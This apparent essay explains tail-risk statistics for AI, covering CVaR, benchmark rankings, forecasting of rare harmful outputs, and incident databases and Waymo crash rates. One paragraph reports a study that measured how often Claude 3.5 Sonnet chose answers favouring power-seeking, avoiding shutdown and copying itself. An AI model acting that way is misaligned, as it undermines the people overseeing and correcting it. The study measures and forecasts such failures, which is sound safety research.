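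The measures also differ in how much they vary between samples. In 95% of samples of 1,000 events, the tenth-largest value, which estimates the 99th percentile, lies between about 15 and 35, while the maximum lies between about 42 and 1,160. The average of the ten largest values estimates the CVaR, which is 64.6, but in a typical sample this average is only about 50. It tends to fall short for the same reason the sample mean tends to fall short of the true mean.

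For yes/no harms, CVaR adds no information beyond the harm rate. With a harm rate of 0.1%, the worst 5% of outputs contain one harmful output for every 49 harmless ones, so the CVaR is 0.02, or 20 times the harm rate. At any harm rate above 5%, the CVaR is 1. The common shortcut of averaging all values at or above the 95th percentile can give the wrong CVaR. When the harm rate is 0.1%, the 95th percentile is 0, so the shortcut averages every output and gives the ordinary mean. Exceedance probability also adds nothing, because for a yes/no harm it equals the harm rate.

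### The dispute over CVaR in banking

A quantile does not change when the cases beyond it get worse. Suppose a product update makes the worst 0.5% of events in the running example ten times as severe. The 99th percentile stays at 21.5, while the CVaR of the worst 1% rises from 64.6 to about 526.

Bank regulators changed their main measure of market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, largely for this reason. In 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital standards, proposed replacing value at risk, then measured at 99%, with expected shortfall, the banking term for CVaR. It proposed a 97.5% level for expected shortfall in 2013 and adopted the change in its 2016 standard. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. In the running example they are 21.5 and 35.1, so the new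 measure requires more capital when the tail is heavy.

Value at risk can also be higher for two risks combined than the sum of their separate values. Suppose each of two independent AI services has a 0.8% chance of causing a loss of 100 in a given month. The 99% value at risk of each service is 0, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. Together they have a 1.6% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is 100. An organisation could keep this risk out of its reports by measuring each service separately. The CVaR of the worst 1% is 80 for each service and about 101 for both together, and the CVaR of combined risks never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs.

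The main statistical objection to CVaR predates the Basel change. In 2010 Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo showed in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* that the usual estimate of CVaR from past losses is not robust in Hampel's sense, whereas the estimate of a quantile generally is. They also showed that any measure that never penalises combining risks cannot have a robust estimate of this kind. For example, if someone records the largest of 1,000 events as 1,280 instead of 128, the estimated CVaR of the worst 1% rises by 115, from about 50 to about 165, while the estimated 99th percentile does not change.

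Steven Kou, Xianhua Peng and Chris Heyde argued in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords* (2013) that a measure written into regulation has to be robust, since otherwise two banks with nearly the same losses could face very different requirements. They proposed the median shortfall, which is the median rather than the mean of the losses beyond the quantile. For the worst 1%, it equals the 99.5th percentile, which is 34.2 in the running example. Like the ordinary median, it would not change if every event beyond it became ten times as severe, even though those events cause 79% of the harm within the worst 1%.

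Volker Krätschmer, Alexander Schied and Henryk Zähle argued in 2014 that Hampel's criterion is too coarse a test of robustness, because it puts every estimator that responds to the far tail, including the ordinary mean, in one class. They proposed degrees of robustness instead, and by that standard CVaR is robust against changes that do not make the tail too heavy. Paul Embrechts, Bin Wang and Ruodu Wang found in 2015 that value at risk can be less stable than CVaR when nobody knows how several risks depend on each other.

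The objection matters most where nobody can check the extreme records. For 1,000 outputs, the CVaR of the worst 1% depends on ten cases, and an AI developer can have people read all ten. The developer can also publish the quantile and median shortfall beside the CVaR. If these are 21.5, 34.2 and 64.6 respectively, a reader can see that a few events dominate even within the worst 1%, which the CVaR alone would not show.

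### Do tail measures rank language models differently?

IBM researchers applied tail measures to language models as early as 2023. Their paper, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), compares models by tail value at risk, another name for CVaR. Higher scores are better, so the tail is at the low end. One model dominates another to second order if, for every fraction p between 0 and 1, the average of its worst fraction p of scores is at least as good as the other's. At p = 1 this average is the ordinary mean, so a dominant model also has at least as good a mean. First-order dominance compares quantiles at every p instead of these averages.

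A real model often dominates another over part of the range but not the rest. The researchers therefore measured the size of the violations of dominance for every pair of models and ranked each model by its average violation.

Nitsure and colleagues also point out that rankings based on the mean and standard deviation can contradict this ordering. Suppose one model scores 0 on every task, while another scores 0 on 90% of tasks and 10 on the rest. The second model is never worse, but its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3. Ranking by mean minus standard deviation therefore puts it below the first model, at −2 against 0. This happens because the standard deviation penalises unusually good results as heavily as unusually bad ones.

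The researchers tested twelve models on 5,000 instructions with eight automatic measures of quality. Flan-T5, an older Google model, came fifth or sixth by mean win rate, the kind of figure many leaderboards used, but last by the tail-based ranking. The quantile-based rankings also placed it low, at eighth or eleventh depending on how the eight measures were combined. A win rate counts how often a model beats the others, so it misses how badly the model fails when it loses. The result is good evidence against ranking models by win rate, but weaker evidence against averaging scores, because a win rate is not an average score.

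Their main tail ranking is also less sensitive to extremes than its name suggests. Before combining the measures, they replaced each score with its percentile rank among the outputs of all models. If the worst output were ten times worse, its rank would not change, so neither would the tail average. Using ranks limits the effect of a single outlying score, but it also discards information about how severe a real failure was.

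In a second experiment, five models each completed about 20,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* ten times. The quantile-based and tail-based rankings agreed for the full set of prompts and differed in only a few cases when the researchers separated toxic from non-toxic prompts.

A more recent study makes CVaR its main measure. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Three judge models scored every response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. With h₁ to h₄ for the four combined scores, the risk score of a response is

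L = −Σᵢ log(1 − hᵢ),

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Four scores of 0.5 give 2.8, and a single score of 0.9 gives 2.3. The study ranks models by the average L of the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts per model. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, is the share of a model's total score that those prompts contribute.

| Model | Mean | CVaR of the worst 5% | Share from the worst 5% |
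|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

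The mean and CVaR rank the eleven models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair: Gemini 1.5 Pro has the lower CVaR, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lower mean. This difference is doubtful because the two means are almost equal and the 95% intervals for the two CVaRs overlap (3.15 to 3.83 and 3.30 to 4.25).

Abhishek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that averages hide the worst failures. They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no pair with similar means in their main results differs by nearly that much. They also describe GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat as a "decision flip", but these models rank seventh and eighth by both average risk and CVaR, and the 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs includes zero.

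The rankings agree partly because the worst 5% of prompts contribute a fifth to a half of the total (last column), so the mean is already partly a tail measure. The CVaR still adds information about where the risk lies. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total comes from about 45 prompts, so its developer could greatly reduce the total by studying those. Llama 3.1 405B has problems on many more prompts.

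The choice of judge affected the models' ranking more than the choice between mean and CVaR. Leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge reversed the order of three of the 55 pairs of models, while switching from CVaR to mean reversed one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models tested.

The size of the CVaR also depends on the scale. A score of 1 on any of the four dimensions adds 13.8 to L with the study's constant of one in a million, but would add 6.9 with a constant of one in a thousand. The order of the models is less sensitive to such choices, since CVaRs calculated on two bounded scales gave similar rankings. Abhishek and colleagues treat the scores as a way to compare models on these prompts, and warn that a low score may only mean that a model often refused to answer.

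### Forecasting the worst query from the ten riskiest

A test set of n queries will probably contain no examples of a failure that occurs much less often than once in n queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, estimates the risk of such failures by measuring how the highest failure probability of any single query grows with the number of queries, then extending the trend.

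The researchers first estimate the query risk p of every query in a test set. They then convert each risk to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out small probabilities. A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a risk of 1% has −1.5 and a risk of 50% has 0.4.

Next they take the ten highest scores. If the test set has m queries, the i-th highest score has a share S = i/m of queries at or above it. They fit a straight line to the ten points by ordinary least squares:

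log S = aψ + b.

The forecast of the highest risk among n queries uses the score ψ that one query in n is expected to reach. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast risk is e^(−e^(−ψ)).

On the original scale, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line puts the one-in-100 query at a risk of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query at 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two-thirds again. The last column of the table shows the results if the second risk is 10^(−4.5) instead.

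| Number of queries | Forecast highest risk | Forecast with the lower second point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0004 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | 0.013 |

A threefold difference at 1,000 queries becomes nearly sixfold at 100,000. We should expect such differences between test sets when the line is fitted to only ten points.

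The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For a broad class of distributions, the chance of exceeding a high value falls roughly exponentially, which corresponds to a tail index of 0. The researchers assume that the scores ψ belong to this class, so they don't have to estimate a tail index. Such estimates are unreliable even with thousands of prompts, but the forecast will be wrong if the assumption fails beyond the range of the test.

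The researchers checked the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast with the actual value. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the tested model would write one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without repeated sampling.

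They compared the results with a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, using their mean and standard deviation, and estimates the extremes from it. This is equivalent to fitting a lognormal distribution to −log p. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Ten highest scores | Lognormal fitted to all scores |
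|---|---|---|
| Error for the highest query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error for the share of queries above a set risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error for the chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, while the lognormal's error was a factor of about 230. The lognormal forecasts were also too low more than twice as often, and forecasting too low is the more dangerous error.

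More data helped the method based on the ten highest scores much more than it helped the lognormal. When the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the first method's error for the highest query risk fell from 2.0 to 1.3, while the lognormal's fell only from 2.4 to 2.3. The lognormal's error for the share of queries above a set risk rose from 3.3 to 4.0. A larger sample gives a more precise mean and standard deviation, but these mostly describe ordinary queries, so the extra precision does not correct the normal curve if its tail is wrong.

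The errors are very uneven. The method based on the ten highest scores was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. For the average error to reach 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 2,000. The average error on the ordinary probability scale was below 0.02, so many of these misses concern tiny probabilities. Forecasting one in a billion when the true risk is one in a million is a thousandfold error. It would seldom change a decision about a few thousand uses, but it could change a decision about a billion.

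A smaller experiment measured something closer to the harm that developers care about. The researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 10,000 queries at least 100 times each and counted those with a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error for the highest query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Part of the improvement comes from the narrower range of possible outcomes, which spans only about two orders of magnitude because 100 samples cannot show a nonzero risk below 1%. The method also correctly forecast whether the highest risk would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later used to measure small query risks, could make such tests possible with fewer samples.

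The researchers also tested for misaligned behaviour by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal forecasts. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it has real tools.

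No forecast in the study covered more than three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and a new product can attract requests that no earlier user made.

### Reaching the tail in stages

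In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues published RARETRAP, a method that generates cases from further and further out in the tail instead of extending a line. They apply it to two kinds of runaway response, very long answers and endless repetition, and estimate the probability that a response exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 20,000 tokens.

The first stage sends 1,000 random prompts to the model and records the length of each response. The first threshold is the length that a tenth of the responses reach, and the 100 prompts that produced them serve as seeds. At each step, the method changes a seed slightly and sends the new prompt to the model. The new prompt replaces the old one if its response still reaches the threshold and it passes a second rule, which keeps the prompts in proportion to their original probabilities. Otherwise the old prompt stays. The 100 seeds and the results of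 900 such steps form the next 1,000 cases, all of which reach the threshold. The next threshold is the length that a tenth of these cases reach.

The stages are nested, so their probabilities multiply. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

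or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced 1.2 such responses on average and had a 29% chance of producing none. If the cases within each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, compared with 90% for ordinary sampling. The real error is larger than 17%, because many cases descend from the same seeds.

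The method's advantage over ordinary sampling shrinks for more common events. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%, so 1,900 ordinary prompts would have produced about 25 responses of that length. Eshra and colleagues checked the method against ordinary sampling in four settings, with five runs each. In all four, the average of the runs fell inside ordinary sampling's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

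None of these figures estimates how often the models produce runaway responses in real use, because the prompts are artificial. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 positions in the embedding space of a "surrogate" language model. It then picks the token nearest to each position and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt, which need not make sense. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

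Changing the surrogate changes the distribution of prompts, which can greatly change the estimated probability. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% with a small Qwen model, a 59-fold difference. Both figures can be correct, each for its own set of prompts. Using the same surrogate for every model allows a like-for-like comparison. With the small Qwen model as surrogate, the probability ranged from about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, but the order might differ for prompts that people write.

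The experiments also show how much quartiles can miss. With the small Qwen surrogate, the quartiles of response length for GPT-OSS-20B were 231, 329 and 527 tokens, but about 1.8% of responses reached 20,000. Those responses alone add at least 364 tokens to the mean, which is more than the median length. A company that based its computing budget on the quartiles would set it too low.

The staged approach needs a severity score that rises gradually. If the harm is rare and scored yes or no, nearly all of the first 1,000 responses score 0, so no threshold separates the most dangerous tenth from the rest. A judge's five-level scale causes a milder version of this problem, because many responses tie at each level, and Eshra and colleagues say ties can bias the estimate. A developer could replace the verdict with a finer score, such as the probability of a harmful answer. To estimate deployment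 frequencies, the developer would also have to start from real conversations and find small changes to them that preserve how common each kind of conversation is.

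## How should AI incident counts and severities be summarised?

Test results indicate what a model might do, while incident records list harm that somebody has already noticed and reported. For a system in use, the expected total harm over a period is

exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × average severity,

where exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven, users or conversations. The number of incidents on record also depends on the share that people report. If that number doubles, the system may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, therefore estimate harm and exposure separately before they judge whether a risk is growing.

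### One bad month in twelve

Suppose a developer logs 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 62 incidents over twelve months. The five-number summary is 0, 1.5, 2, 3, 62, with a median of 2, and the mean is 7. The median describes an ordinary month well, but multiplying it by twelve gives 24 incidents, far fewer than the 84 that occurred. Multiplying the mean by twelve gives the right total, although eleven of the twelve months had fewer than 7 incidents.

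Whether 84 is a good guide to next year depends on why the last month was so bad. If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a month, the number in a month follows the Poisson distribution,

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!,

whose variance equals its mean. The first eleven months are compatible with this, since their mean is 2 and their variance 1.2. With the last month included, the mean is 7 and the variance 301, or 43 times the mean. Statisticians call counts overdispersed when their variance exceeds their mean. Even at a steady rate of 7 a month, the chance of 62 or more incidents in one month would be about 1 in 10³⁶, so something must have changed.

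A rise from 2 incidents a month to 62 may be due to increased use. If use grew from 1 million conversations a month to 31 million, the rate stayed at 2 incidents per million and the system became no more dangerous.

Alternatively, one faulty update may have caused 60 of the 62 incidents. The year then had 25 separate causes, of which 24 produced one incident each and one produced 60. If causes arise independently and each produces K incidents, the ratio of variance to mean is

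E[K²]/E[K] = (24 × 1² + 60²)/(24 × 1 + 60) = 3,624/84 ≈ 43,

the same as in the data. Someone who treated the 84 incidents as independent would put the annual rate at 84 with a 95% margin of 18. Counting by cause gives a margin of 118, which is larger than the estimate itself.

A more useful forecast separates the two kinds of cause. The developer can expect about 24 ordinary incidents a year. There has been only one large failure, so the exact 95% interval for the rate of large failures runs from 0.03 to 5.6 a year, and one case is almost no basis for predicting how large the next will be.

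Analysts often model overdispersed counts with the negative binomial distribution, which has mean μ and variance μ + φμ². *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 75 autonomous vehicle incidents between 2014 and 2025. The monthly counts had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, so the negative binomial fitted hardly better than the Poisson. The median monthly count was zero because 57% of the months had no incidents.

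For deepfakes, the same researchers used φ = 1.5. At an average of 10 incidents a month, this gives a variance of 160 instead of 10. The wider error bars are appropriate, but someone has to read the incident reports to find out whether a bad month came from one cause or many, because the model doesn't distinguish between them.

### What the incident databases count

A spike in incident counts can also come from the way people compile the record. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents, and editors group them into incidents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, so what those people happen to read strongly influences what the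 database contains.

Editors also create clusters when they add older incidents in batches. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) explains that some came from older reporting, including a concentrated set from Kosovo. A chart of incidents by date of entry would show a surge even if nothing unusual happened in those months. Dating incidents by when they occurred avoids this, but leaves the latest months incomplete because some incidents are reported late. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days.

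The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor that uses language models to classify clusters of news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so news of a court hearing months after an accident can create a second entry for the same event.

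No automatic rule for joining reports avoids this problem entirely. *RiskNet* groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. On a test set with 351 known incidents, it found 476. If it split incidents in the full collection at the same rate, the true number would be about 40,000. A looser rule, which also joined two reports if both matched a third, put more than 260,000 reports into a single group. The largest group under the stricter rule has 151 reports, but this may reflect the search limit rather than the peak of press coverage, because each of the method's two searches retrieves at most 150 similar reports.

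The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) must decide by hand what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes patterns of events that have no clear boundary, and unavoidable uncertainty about cause and severity. The database also records "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as events with causes, harms and systems similar to those of an earlier incident. Editors could therefore record sixty failures from one update as sixty incidents or as one incident with variants. Either choice is defensible, but trends in the counts are meaningless if the editors switch between them.

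The way incidents are counted can greatly change the totals. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID and the OECD monitor for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. An automated count of the harm in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase because they summarised estimates for whole platforms instead of single events. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

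They also estimated the harm by combining OpenAI's published figures on such conversations with data on ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users in the United States. By this estimate, the number of US conversations in which users sought support about these subjects rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while the number grew by two thirds. The yearly figures are rough because the researchers took results from conversations that OpenAI had chosen as challenging and applied them to all conversations and all chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose.

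Autonomous vehicles are one of the few areas where press-based counts can be compared with mandatory ones. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report collisions within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports in a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost none, but the AIID count rose slightly. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in press coverage.

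### How severe are the recorded incidents?

Most recorded incidents get low severity ratings. Under one coding scheme, the AI Incident Database lists 46 incidents with negligible harm, 19 with minor, 12 with moderate and 6 with severe harm. Another 16 are unclear. Among the 83 with a definite rating, the median is negligible and the upper quartile is minor. The scheme gives near misses the same rating as actual harm, so the ratings do not measure how many people were killed or injured.

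MIT's AI Incident Tracker covers more of the database. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident on ten kinds of harm. MIT cautions that the underlying reports are voluntary and vary in quality. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed a June 2026 export with 1,498 incidents rated from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 (negligible) and 10 were rated 5.

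Giudici and colleagues stress that the numbers 1 to 5 give only the order of the severity levels. Averaging the ratings treats them as amounts, so an incident at level 5 counts five times as much as one at level 1. On that basis, the ten incidents at level 5 would account for only 4% as much loss as the 1,166 at level 1. If each level instead meant ten times the loss of the one below, those ten would account for 86 times as much.

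Giudici and colleagues instead calculate an index of how concentrated the ratings are, and suggest that the most concentrated kinds of harm may deserve closer attention. Environmental harm has the highest index, at 0.461. However, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reports only one incident with a direct environmental rating above negligible. The index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the rating levels, regardless of which level most of them occupy. If every incident were rated negligible throughout, the index would be 0.462. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, but that makes the index a poor guide to priorities.

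A severity scale can also measure the wrong thing. Abraham and colleagues weighted their 75 vehicle incidents by national-security impact, counting 1 for negligible, 3 for minor, 10 for substantial and 50 for severe. They rated 33 incidents negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, for a total of 180. Yet the incidents include the deaths of a Tesla driver in 2016 and of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Rating these two severe would raise the total to at least 274. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend an established crash-injury scale.

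### Reporting rules and thresholds

Mandatory reporting could make the record of severe incidents more complete, but current AI rules cover few cases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report to the EU's AI Office. No rule requires the national authorities or the AI Office to combine or publish the reports, and the researchers consider the definition of a serious incident too narrow.

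California's SB 53 applies only to a few frontier developers. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but does not require public disclosure. New York's RAISE Act has a similar scope and takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty anywhere else.

A count of incidents doesn't show whether they share a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which committed developers to reporting the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. With that information, a regulator could record the 60 failures in the example as 60 incidents with one cause.

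Every reporting rule also has a threshold, and moving it changes the summaries. Suppose a rule covers only events in the running example with a severity of 10 or more. About 3% of events are then reported, and their median severity is 15.9, ten times the true median. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 5, the number of reports grows 2.8-fold, although nothing has become more dangerous. The total reported severity rises by only 41%, because the added events are the mildest ones. When tails are heavy, the total is therefore less sensitive to the threshold than the count. Comparing counts over time requires a fixed threshold at or above the highest one in force during the period.

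### Waymo's miles and crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the miles its cars drive as well as their crashes. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also gives rates for more serious outcomes, which amount to exceedance probabilities, the chance per mile of a crash at least that severe.

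The crash counts in the table follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as known and the crashes as independent.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
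| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

These data leave little doubt that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on the streets they use. A median severity would be of little use here because the typical collision is very mild. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour.

The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The human rate also depends on the unit, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The national rate for 2022 is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles and correctly compares them with a human rate that also counts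 vehicles.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

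In *Rise of the machines*, researchers removed hundreds of redundant records from the federal crash data, then judged from the crash descriptions that only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes, from all companies, were serious enough for a person to report. Comparing the raw counts would have made driverless cars look far worse than they are. The paper calls this method of coding crash descriptions unsustainable as fleets grow. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them.

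Deaths are much harder to assess than injuries. Human drivers cover roughly 100 million miles between fatal crashes (TechYes, 2023). At that rate, 271 million miles would bring 2.7 fatal crashes on average, with a 7% chance of none. By the rule of three, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need about 300 million miles to show that its rate is below the human rate, and 1.5 billion to show that it is below a fifth of the human rate. The human figure is also only roughly comparable, because Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways.

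A fault in shared software could hit many cars at once, which would break the assumption of independence. If such a fault occurs once in a billion miles, there is a 76% chance that it has not appeared yet. It would have to cause about 3,100 injury crashes each time to cancel Waymo's advantage in those crashes, which is hard to imagine because someone can stop the fleet. But ten fatal crashes each time would match the human fatal-crash rate. The record is therefore strong evidence about common injuries and much weaker evidence about rare events with many deaths.

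### When one event dominates the record

At the α of about 0.7 cited earlier for data breaches, the largest breach typically accounts for about 30% of all exposed records. Collecting more data does not reduce that share, because a larger dataset usually includes an even larger breach.

If breaches followed this power law exactly, with a minimum size of 1, the median size would be 2.7. The largest of 1,000 breaches would typically be about 32,600, twelve times the total of 2,700 estimated by multiplying the median by 1,000. A record with ten times as many breaches would typically have a total 27 times as large. The annual number of breaches is therefore a poor guide to the annual damage, whereas for injury crashes the count and its exposure are most of what a reader needs.

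It is unknown how closely AI incidents resemble data breaches. Analysts can count and add exposed records, but AI incident databases mostly rate severity in a few levels, and the power law's exponent, α, can't be estimated from those ratings. Even for breaches, a power law is not the only curve that fits the data.

The size of the worst AI incident will also depend on who can stop it. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber suspended its self-driving tests within days. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfake software, which thousands of people have copied and no company can recall. A developer can likewise withdraw a harmful update to a hosted model, but a flaw in a model with downloadable weights could keep causing incidents for years.
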